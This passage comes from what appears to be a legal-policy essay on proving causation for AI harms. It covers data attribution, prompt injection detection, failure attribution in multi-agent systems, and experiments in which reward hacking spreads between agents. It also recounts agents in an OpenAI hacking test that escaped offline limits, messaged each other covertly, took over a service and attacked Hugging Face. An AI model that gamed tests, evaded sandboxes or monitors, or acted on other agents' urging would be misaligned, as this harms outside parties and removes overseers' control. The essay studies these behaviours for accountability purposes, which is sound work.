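Repeating a fact across many documents also makes those documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had supplied each answer. When each fact appeared in one document, an attribution method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK placed fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents in its top 50. EK-FAC, a method that approximates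 the Hessian more fully, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

Yu and colleagues found that part of the problem was averaging the scores of all the words in a document when only a few contained the fact. They used only the highest-scoring words and changed the loss so that words the model already predicted confidently still contributed, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. These changes make the 50 documents easier to find, but they do not make any one of them a but-for cause.

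The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids the double zero. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint result among the participants. Imagine adding the pages to the training data one at a time and crediting each with the change it makes when it arrives. If A comes first, A gets all the credit, because B then changes nothing. If B comes first, B gets it all. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so each page gets one half. In general, the share of participant i out of n is

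φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S is any group that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is how strongly the behaviour appears after training on that group. Page A has two such groups. The empty group contributes ½ × (1 − 0), and the group containing only B contributes ½ × (1 − 1), for a total of one half.

An exact calculation needs a training run for every possible group, and 20 pages already form more than a million groups. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) mentions a cheaper version, In-Run Data Shapley, which approximates the value from calculations made during training. It also describes Shapley methods as a way to guarantee theoretical fairness. They are fair in the sense that participants who contribute equally get equal shares and the shares add up to the whole. But someone has to decide who the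 participants are, and that decision can change the shares completely:

| Participants | Share of page A | Share of page B | Share of the third participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
| Pages A and B, and a copy of B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 for the copy |
| Pages A and B, and the developer's decision to train on unchecked data | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 for the developer |

On a $10 million loss, the publisher of page A would owe $5 million, $3.3 million or $1.7 million, depending on the row, even though page A is the same in every row. The developer's share is large in the last row because no overdose happens without its decision, whereas either page can replace the other. Choosing whether to list the developer's decision, and whether to count a page and its copy once or twice, requires judgements about responsibility that mathematics cannot provide, much like those courts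 make about proximate cause.

### Data that is harmless until someone mixes it

Repeated documents have at least some effect on their own, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found training examples that had almost none until they added harmless ones. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user with a particular name. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the request contained that name, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the original lists alone had no such effect.

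They attribute this to the contrast that the ordinary lists provide. When every example contains both a list of numbers and the name, the data connects the German-speaking source with the lists as much as with the name. Once most lists come without the name, the name distinguishes the unusual ones.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a test, and 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. When they replaced most of those examples with ordinary ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent, but only when the instructions resembled those in the test-gaming examples. The experiments used small models and data the researchers designed for the purpose, so they do not show how often this happens by accident.

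The German experiment also shows a weakness in the Shapley value. Neither the unusual lists nor the ordinary ones had any effect alone, so both were but-for causes, and each set gets half the credit. The two web pages also got half each, although neither was a but-for cause. If one company had supplied the unusual lists and another the ordinary ones, the second company would bear half the responsibility for a trait that its data did not contain. The Shapley value measures contribution, so even a perfectly careful supplier can be given a large share of the responsibility.

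Reading the data may not help either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes research in which a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a model that preferred owls. Misalignment can also spread through data that appears harmless, but only if the two models share a base model. In a stress test at Anthropic, described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues had Claude write training data that passed a screening system but still misaligned a small research model. There may also be no bad document to find. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) points out that a model can invent a harmful statement without having trained on any one problematic text.

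Records of where data came from may therefore be more useful than reading its contents again. If the developer knows which model generated a set of number lists, it can test that model for unwanted traits. A supplier can check only its own data, but the company that combines the data can also test the result, so that company is probably the least-cost avoider for hazards of this kind.

### Pythia and random assignment

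A developer can make later causal analysis much easier by selecting some of its training data at random before training begins. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this for copyright cases, where a court may want to know whether a developer's choices made a model memorise protected text. They demonstrated the method on Pythia, a language model whose training data is open to inspection.

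Pythia's training data combines 22 datasets, and its creators repeated some high-quality documents up to three times. They also set some documents aside at random for testing, so a Wikipedia article could have appeared three times in training or not at all, by chance. As in a drug trial, the difference between the two groups estimates the effect of including an article. Wei and colleagues compared up to 1,000 documents from each group and found that including a document, even repeatedly, made little difference to how well Pythia could reproduce it.

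That result would help a developer accused of giving extra weight to a newspaper's articles. But as with the two web pages, duplicated text can make the effect of including a page look smaller than it is. If page A is set aside and page B contains the same text, the model may reproduce page A anyway. The method also measures an average over many documents, so it can show that a choice generally increases memorisation but not what caused a particular answer.

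Wei and colleagues could not use random assignment to study whole datasets, because Pythia's creators had included all 22. Instead they looked at whether the model did better on text that resembled a lot of other training text, and used the pattern to predict the effect of removing each dataset. They predicted that most removals would matter little, but that removing a collection of legal texts or one of biomedical papers would have a noticeable effect. This is a correlation based on only 22 data points, and Wei and colleagues sensibly treat it as a guide to which experiments are worth running.

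The legal proposal resembles the European rules on disclosure. A judge could require the developer to prove that its training choices did not substantially increase memorisation, or could presume the worst about choices it refused to reveal. Developers appear able to produce such evidence when they need it. In the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta*, for example, Meta ran additional ablations to justify its choice of training data.

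Holding back a random sample of training data takes little effort, but a developer has to do it before training, when nobody knows which harms will lead to court cases. A developer could reasonably do this for medical dosing tables, but hardly for every subject on which a model might give bad advice.

### What could count as proof

Evidence about a whole training run can show that causation is more likely than not, as an ordinary civil case requires. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, 4.3 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned before the extra training and 15.7 per cent afterwards. The formula used earlier for suicides among chatbot users gives (15.7 − 4.3) / 15.7, so 73 per cent of the misaligned answers would not have happened without that training. The 15.7 per cent is each model's worst result during training, so a finished product might do better, but any rate above 8.6 per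 cent, double the original rate, would still meet the civil standard.

This identifies the company that ran the training but not the supplier of a particular file. Most victims only need to identify the company. The family in the dosing case cannot prove whether page A or page B caused the overdose, but the developer used both. If the developer removed both pages and retrained the model, and the assistant then gave the correct dose, the family would have good evidence against the developer without having to choose between the pages. Retraining would be affordable if the error entered during fine-tuning, but probably not if it entered during pretraining.

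The goblin evidence would probably also meet the civil standard, even without retraining, because several independent comparisons agree and OpenAI itself accepted the conclusion. A plaintiff could use OpenAI's statement that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards to creature metaphors as an admission about causation. However, the word "unknowingly" would help OpenAI against a charge of negligence, though much less if the company made the same mistake again.

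An exact influence calculation on a fine-tuned model could support a claim against whoever supplied the fine-tuning data, if an expert then removed the suspected examples, retrained the model and found that the harmful answer disappeared. A ranking of pretraining examples is too inaccurate to support such a claim. Even in Sindlinger and colleagues' best result for facts, most sentences in the top ten lacked one half of the fact, and American federal judges can exclude expert evidence if the method's error rate is too high. A Shapley value might help to divide damages among parties already found liable, once the court had decided whom to include, but it cannot establish that any of them caused the harm.

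Engineers can act on much weaker evidence than courts can, because their mistakes do less harm. If three or four of ten suspected documents contributed to a fault, a developer can delete all ten from its next training run and lose almost nothing, whereas a court that made all ten authors pay would be wrong about most of them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data without having to work out how much the reward and the data had each contributed.

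## Tracing an agent's action to prompts, messages and other agents

Anyone who can run the same model can test whether a sentence in a prompt caused a harmful answer by deleting the sentence and trying again, which costs about as much as an ordinary request. A developer may have to retrain the model to test whether a training document caused the answer. Deletion experiments can show that an instruction, or a message from another agent, made a harmful action more likely, but they are much less useful for deciding what share of the blame each party deserves.

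### Deleting parts of the prompt

An agent's context is everything it has in front of it when it acts, including instructions, documents, search results and messages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a way to score each part of the context by how much it contributed to an answer:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and calculate how probable the original answer is given what remains. Call this probability p.
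3. Repeat this at least 32 times with different random selections.
4. Fit the formula log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … , where vᵢ is 1 if part i stayed in and 0 if it was deleted.

The weight wᵢ is the score of part i. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a sum of weights can take any value. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

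The scores identify the text that led the model to its answer, whether or not it supports that answer. If a model misreads a sentence about drug doses, a search for supporting text will find nothing, but ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. It can also find a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page or email to take control of an agent. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is an easy case because a single passage accounts for most of the agent's behaviour.

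Long agent conversations are harder to trace. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite with 64 runs to conversations that typically had 77 sentences, which left more unknown weights than measurements. The results improved when the researchers traced the agent's action back to the messages behind it, and then traced those messages back in the same way. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to guarantee a good estimate for every part at once.

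A model may also give the same answer without the prompt, because it learned the answer in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that existing methods give each passage one score, which does not separate the passage's influence from that of training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a classifier meant to distinguish the two. When the model already knew a fact and the passage in front of it was irrelevant, the classifier traced 92 per cent of answers to the model's memory, so it was wrong up to 8 per cent of the time. None of these tests measures how often a method names the wrong cause of an agent's harmful action, which is the error rate a court would want.

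### Two nearly harmless instructions

Suppose an agent manages files for a company's customers. The deployer has told it to free up space whenever a disk is nearly full, and a user has told it not to ask for approval. The agent then deletes the only copy of a customer's records. Investigators recreate the situation with dummy files and run the agent 1,000 times with each combination of instructions.

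| Instructions given | Runs in which the agent deletes the records |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Free up space | 3% |
| Don't ask for approval | 4% |
| Both | 60% |

Removing the deployer's instruction cuts the deletion rate from 60 to 4 per cent, so about 93 per cent of the deletions would not have happened without it. The figure for the user's instruction is 95 per cent. Each instruction was very probably a but-for cause, but the two figures cannot serve as shares of the damages because they add up to far more than 100 per cent.

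The Shapley value, which averages each party's effect over every order of arrival, does produce shares:

- Deployer's instruction: ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (60 − 4) = 29 points
- User's instruction: ½ × (4 − 1) + ½ × (60 − 3) = 30 points

Together, the two instructions account for the whole increase of 59 points. The deployer's instruction alone adds only 2 points, and the user's alone adds 3. The other 54 points appear only when the agent has both instructions, and the Shapley value splits them equally by convention. More runs would measure the 54 points more exactly, but could not show that half of them belong to the deployer.

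ContextCite's formula would describe this case badly because it adds up separate effects and has no term for a combination. Fitted to these four rates without pushing any weights towards zero, it predicts deletion in 5 per cent of runs with the deployer's instruction alone, 7 per cent with the user's alone and 45 per cent with both. These predictions overstate the danger of each instruction alone and understate the danger of the two together.

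The deployer is probably the least-cost avoider, because it could have tested its instruction together with things that users commonly say, which a single user is unlikely to do. Testing the instruction alone might have revealed little to worry about. A similar problem may have occurred at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

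### Which agent failed, and when?

Many products now use a team of agents, in which one plans, another searches the web and a third writes code. When the team fails, an engineer has to read a long log to find out why. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step.

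They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When a run contains several such errors, they choose the earliest. A court that adopted this simple attribution rule would blame the company that made the first such error, even if another company could easily have caught it.

Giving a model the whole log at once was the best method for naming the agent, and it was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Going through the log one step at a time was the best method for finding the exact step, but it succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Random guessing would have found the agent in 12 to 29 per cent of cases and the step in 4 to 19 per cent, depending on the type of system. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all the methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the exact step.

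Scores have since risen:

| Source | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole log at once | 53.5% | Below 14.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One step at a time | Below 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *DeFA* (2026) | One step at a time, retested | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) | ECHO, a newer prompting method | 67–68% | 27% |
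| *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | SDBL, a newer prompting method | 63–69% | 28–40% |

The newer methods still choose the wrong step in most failures, but they often come close. In the *DeFA* tests, the step-by-step method came within three steps of the right one about 60 per cent of the time, which would save an engineer a lot of reading.

Tracing a failure is difficult partly because the right answer can be unclear. The three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that other researchers think looking for a single responsible step is often a mistake. It adds that a method can score better by learning where in a log the labelled step usually is, without analysing the failure.

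A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts' opinions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on teams of agents because it considers finding the error "nearly saturated" when only one agent is involved. But a run with one inserted error is simpler than most real accidents, which may involve several mistakes that matter only in combination, like the two instructions about the files.

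One of the systems in Who&When has five agents, all from the same maker, so a victim would not have to choose between them, just as they would not have to choose between the two web pages with the same mistake. The choice matters when something goes wrong while a traveller's agent and an airline's agent negotiate a booking. In such a case, even with a method that identifies the right agent 68 per cent of the time, the victim would blame the wrong one in about a third of cases.

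The methods are more reliable across many failures than on a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in one system, although they were often wrong about particular runs. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve.

### When cheating spreads

An agent may also do harm because of what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, predictions and analysis in writing beforehand.

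Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier code in a shared record, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four per cent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

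Those figures do not prove that seeing the cheat caused the later cheating. The record came from live teammates, and a team with an especially tempting problem would have had both more cheats in its record and more cheating afterwards. Random assignment removes this doubt because the problem then has no influence on who sees a cheat. In other experiments, Vaid largely removed the same doubt by writing the record in advance. Copies of one model then worked on the same problems with the same instructions, and only the record differed.

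In one of these controlled experiments, 44 per cent of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 96 per cent cheated when it contained one. The 44 per cent is probably so high because the team instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. For an older model, gpt-4.1, the rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent. By the formula used earlier for suicides among chatbot users, the planted cheat accounts for 54 per cent of the cheating by gpt-5.6-luna agents and 90 per cent of the cheating by gpt-4.1 agents. Both figures would meet the civil standard of proof, though the first would do so only narrowly.

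Vaid also measured the effect of a single line. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it. When an extra line told them that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent did. On this comparison, the acceptance accounts for only 29 per cent of the copying. If one company ran the cheating agent and another ran the automatic checker that accepted its work, a victim could probably prove causation against the first company but not the second, even though the checker increased the copying.

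Catching a cheat does not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well when the record had not labelled the cheat, with 20 per cent of agents cheating. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. The effect of a warning therefore depends on the label, much as the danger of one instruction about the files depends on the other instruction.

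Vaid's most striking figure is weaker evidence. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Vaid planted one cheater in each network but did not choose which agents would later have cheating neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Some agents in the networks may therefore have cheated because the honest work around them was failing.

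The results also vary widely with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. An expert witness would therefore have to repeat the experiment with the model and task in dispute, rather than just cite Vaid's percentages.

### Should courts try to reconstruct what happened?

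Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think courts should often give up trying to trace an agent's action to its sources. They argue that an agent chooses its steps partly by chance, so a tiny difference early on can lead to a completely different result. The agent and its user also adapt to each other. After a long exchange, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the result came from the human and which from the machine, which they call "unmappability". They think logs don't solve this problem because they record inputs and outputs but not how the system got from one to the other.

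They conclude that the law should above all be easy to administer. For dangerous uses, they suggest strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that deploy agents, with lower liability for companies that follow good safety practice. For common, smaller harms, they suggest no-fault funds like the American vaccine programme.

Chance is a weaker obstacle than they suppose, because anyone who runs an agent 1,000 times can average it out, as Vaid did when measuring the effect of one line about an audit. Their argument is stronger for long exchanges with a person, because investigators who delete the agent's third message and rerun the conversation cannot know what the user would have typed next. The Who&When scores also support their doubts about logs, since reading a log is usually not enough to find the decisive step. They are also right that some contributions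 cannot be separated, as with the 54 points that belong to neither instruction alone. That is a reason not to divide the damages by measured contribution, but a court can still find that both instructions contributed.

Mukherjee and Chang still see a role for measurement. They end by recommending large-scale logging and Shapley values, which could provide the sort of statistical evidence that courts already accept in discrimination cases.

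In a second article, *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) develop a way to keep asking about fault. They propose the Operational Agency Graph, a diagram in which points represent people, companies and AI agents, and arrows show who influenced whom. The court gives each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight after considering what goal the AI system's makers gave it, what harm they could have foreseen, and how well they built its safeguards.

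In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The developer had rewarded the agent for collecting data quickly, and the developer's own tests had shown that the agent tended to infringe copyright. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy, and the innocent user's is light. If the user had told the agent to get past access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

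The diagram is a sensible way to organise evidence, but its weights are judgements rather than measurements. The example is also easy because the imagined documents are so damning. In the case of the deleted files, the diagram would need one arrow from the deployer and another from the user. Their instructions are almost harmless separately but dangerous together, so a single weight for either arrow would mislead unless the court also recorded the combination.

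Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, offers a more practical test, which is to ask where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Yao calls this an interaction-based framework and uses the agent's timestamped log as the main evidence. In one case, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship.

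The log would show that the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set, but that nobody had asked him to approve it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the method. The developer or deployer may then be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly authorized it to spend, he would bear more of the fault. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

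This test avoids the worst difficulty in Who&When. A court starts with a known harmful act, such as agreeing to the sponsorship, and checks whether anyone approved it, rather than searching 100 steps for the earliest mistake. The test also suggests an answer about the deleted files without splitting the 54 points. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, so the system should have asked for confirmation. The user's wish not to be interrupted would reduce the company's liability but not remove it. The test works less well when one agent copies another. A log can show that an agent read an accepted cheat and then cheated, but not that it would otherwise have been honest, since 44 per cent of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without an accepted cheat to copy.

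Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against real judgments, and that users may start approving everything out of habit. Courts would also have to decide which acts are risky enough to need approval, though that is probably easier than deciding whether a party was 29 or 30 points responsible.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's AI Act and divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies only to claims under the state's discrimination law about important decisions that a covered automated system materially influenced.

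Experiments could help with part of this. If a hiring system rejects too many older applicants, an expert can run the same applications through the developer's default settings and the deployer's own settings, and compare the rejection rates. But two companies whose settings contribute equally to the rejections may not be equally at fault, for example if one had seen the pattern in its tests and the other had no warning of it. The court would still have to turn that difference in fault into percentages, which Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did poorly.

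### Who has the records

Investigators can rerun an agent only if someone has kept what it needs. Ezell and colleagues want companies to retain activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used, and to provide access to the system itself. These are usually in different hands:

| Record | Use in an investigation | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and its settings | Rerunning the agent | Developer |
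| Standing instructions, permissions and approvals | Finding out what the agent had authority to do | Deployer |
| Prompts, written reasoning and actions, with times | Locating the harmful act and testing what led to it | Deployer or developer |
| Web pages, emails and tool responses as the agent received them | Finding planted text or a faulty tool | Deployer or tool provider |
| Other agents' messages and their history | Testing whether the behaviour spread | Whoever ran those agents |

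The written reasoning is useful, but it can leave out the real causes of what a model does. Vaid's agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted, but Vaid trusts the label experiments more for that reason. A saved copy of each web page matters because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If the developer has retired the model and kept no copy, experts can test only a different model, and Vaid found that two models can behave very differently.

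Public databases of AI incidents rarely help trace an agent's action, since reporting is voluntary and companies leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. An agent's logs may contain private information about people not involved in the dispute, so a court may have to restrict who sees them.

Yao points out that the company most likely to be sued often controls the main evidence. Yao would require it to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and would let courts draw an unfavourable conclusion or shift the burden of proof if the logs are missing or selective. These rules put useful pressure on a developer or deployer who is sued, but not on the operator of an outside agent whose bad example the defendant's agent copied, unless the victim can also identify and sue that operator.

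## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI admitted this five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The records of an AI accident are usually scattered among several companies, but here OpenAI had trained the agents, set their task, run them and kept the logs. People still disagree about whether to explain the breach by what the models had learned or by what OpenAI's staff decided, and the choice of explanation affects how easily OpenAI can defend itself.

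### From the first warning to the last shutdown

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but during training in May some had already found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

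| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team noticed some of this around that time, but the work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and made repairs |
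| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face and informed the public |
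| 23–29 July | | Shut down the models involved, finding one last version on 29 July |

An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. The reviewers identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of them joined the attack.

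### What the models had learned

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

OpenAI had encouraged some of this by accident. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Over one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that were off limits and shared data with one another without permission. OpenAI thinks the data sharing grew out of training in which agents are supposed to cooperate through an approved tool.

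The impossible tasks made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. They probably reasoned longest about the tasks they could not solve, so these figures do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of longer reasoning.

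Agents also influenced each other, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because it thought this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and the first treated that as permission. But some agents refused to take part after reading the messages.

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The agents did not need to steal the test's answers, because they had worked out how to produce them within hours of finding each other. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to pass, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

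The evidence about what the agents were trying to do is fairly strong, because they wrote out their reasoning at length. The evidence about the role of training is weaker because, as with ChatGPT's goblins, the only direct test of the rewards' effect would be to retrain the model without them. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

### What OpenAI's staff decided

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the company. It describes 64 days of ordinary operational failures, from the warning on 26 May to the shutdown on 29 July. In May, a team saw agents breaking the rules, and nobody stopped the work. Staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue. After finding that agents had taken over an internal service, OpenAI resumed the tests within two days. The attack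 on Hugging Face began three days after the tests resumed.

They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes. The researchers could be valuable witnesses, though the firings do not prove what managers knew in June.

The article's sequence of decisions is better supported than some of its details. It mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in its entry for 27 June, but METR and Redwood reviewed only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the staff who let the test continue may have seen much less activity. The article also objects that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules for some work. This is a fair criticism of the missing filters, but OpenAI did intend to keep the hacking tests offline, and the agents got around that restriction.

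OpenAI accepts the sequence of events and concedes that missing safeguards and a weak response to early warnings contributed. Some of the best evidence for blaming the company comes from its own experiments. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked outside systems when they ran with the standing instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. By the formula used earlier for suicides among chatbot users, the lack of this setup would account for 99 per cent of the attacks. That figure probably exaggerates how safe the test would have been with the setup, because a hundredth of the 700 attackers would still be seven, and one agent's discovery was enough to bring in many others.

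OpenAI also had a system that reads models' written reasoning and raises an alert when it finds signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on this test. The company estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the system as it stood in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident. Monitoring was probably the least disruptive precaution available, since a system that only raises alerts does not stop a test from measuring a model's full ability. It would have worked only if someone had acted on the alert, which nobody did in June.

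The two accounts are therefore compatible. They agree that OpenAI removed safeguards, staff saw warnings, the tests resumed on 7 July, and no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An engineer retraining the model needs the account of rewards and impossible tasks, while a court or regulator deciding whether OpenAI was careless can learn much more from the account of the alerts and the people who answered them.

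### How an explanation can become a defence

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". The danger comes mainly from the requirement that harm be foreseeable. A detailed causal history can make almost any accident look unforeseeable, because each added cause makes the combination sound less likely. OpenAI's technical report, for example, attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, long persistence and messages that led other agents astray.

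A plaintiff's best reply is to describe the harm more generally, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general type of harm, not the exact way it came about. Hardly anyone could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer that did not work as they thought. But by 7 July OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. It was much easier to foresee that similar agents, given the same kind of task, would break out again and might damage someone else's computers.

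Research into the model's behaviour can also hurt the company. OpenAI has now admitted in writing that it rewarded cheating, gave its agents tasks that none of its models had ever solved and left its monitor off. So the warning is right about where investigators should begin, but they would be unwise to ignore the model. The article also oversimplifies when it concludes that nothing suggests the agents were beyond control. OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting them down, but repairing the internal service did not keep them from communicating again the day after the tests resumed.

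### California's AB 316

California no longer allows the crudest version of this defence. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's author was thinking more of chatbots than of hackers, and the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

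The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this defence. It gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In the dosing case, the developer could not argue in its defense that the assistant had chosen the dose on its own, but it could still point to the deployer's disabled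 check, the nurse's use of pounds or the child's illness.

Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove everything that a claim for negligence or a defective product normally requires, including causation, so the law creates neither strict liability nor a presumption. Today it probably raises the chance of proving a case (q in the earlier formula) by very little. It may matter more as agents work for longer without supervision, because it will then more often be true that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

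### LASST v. OpenAI

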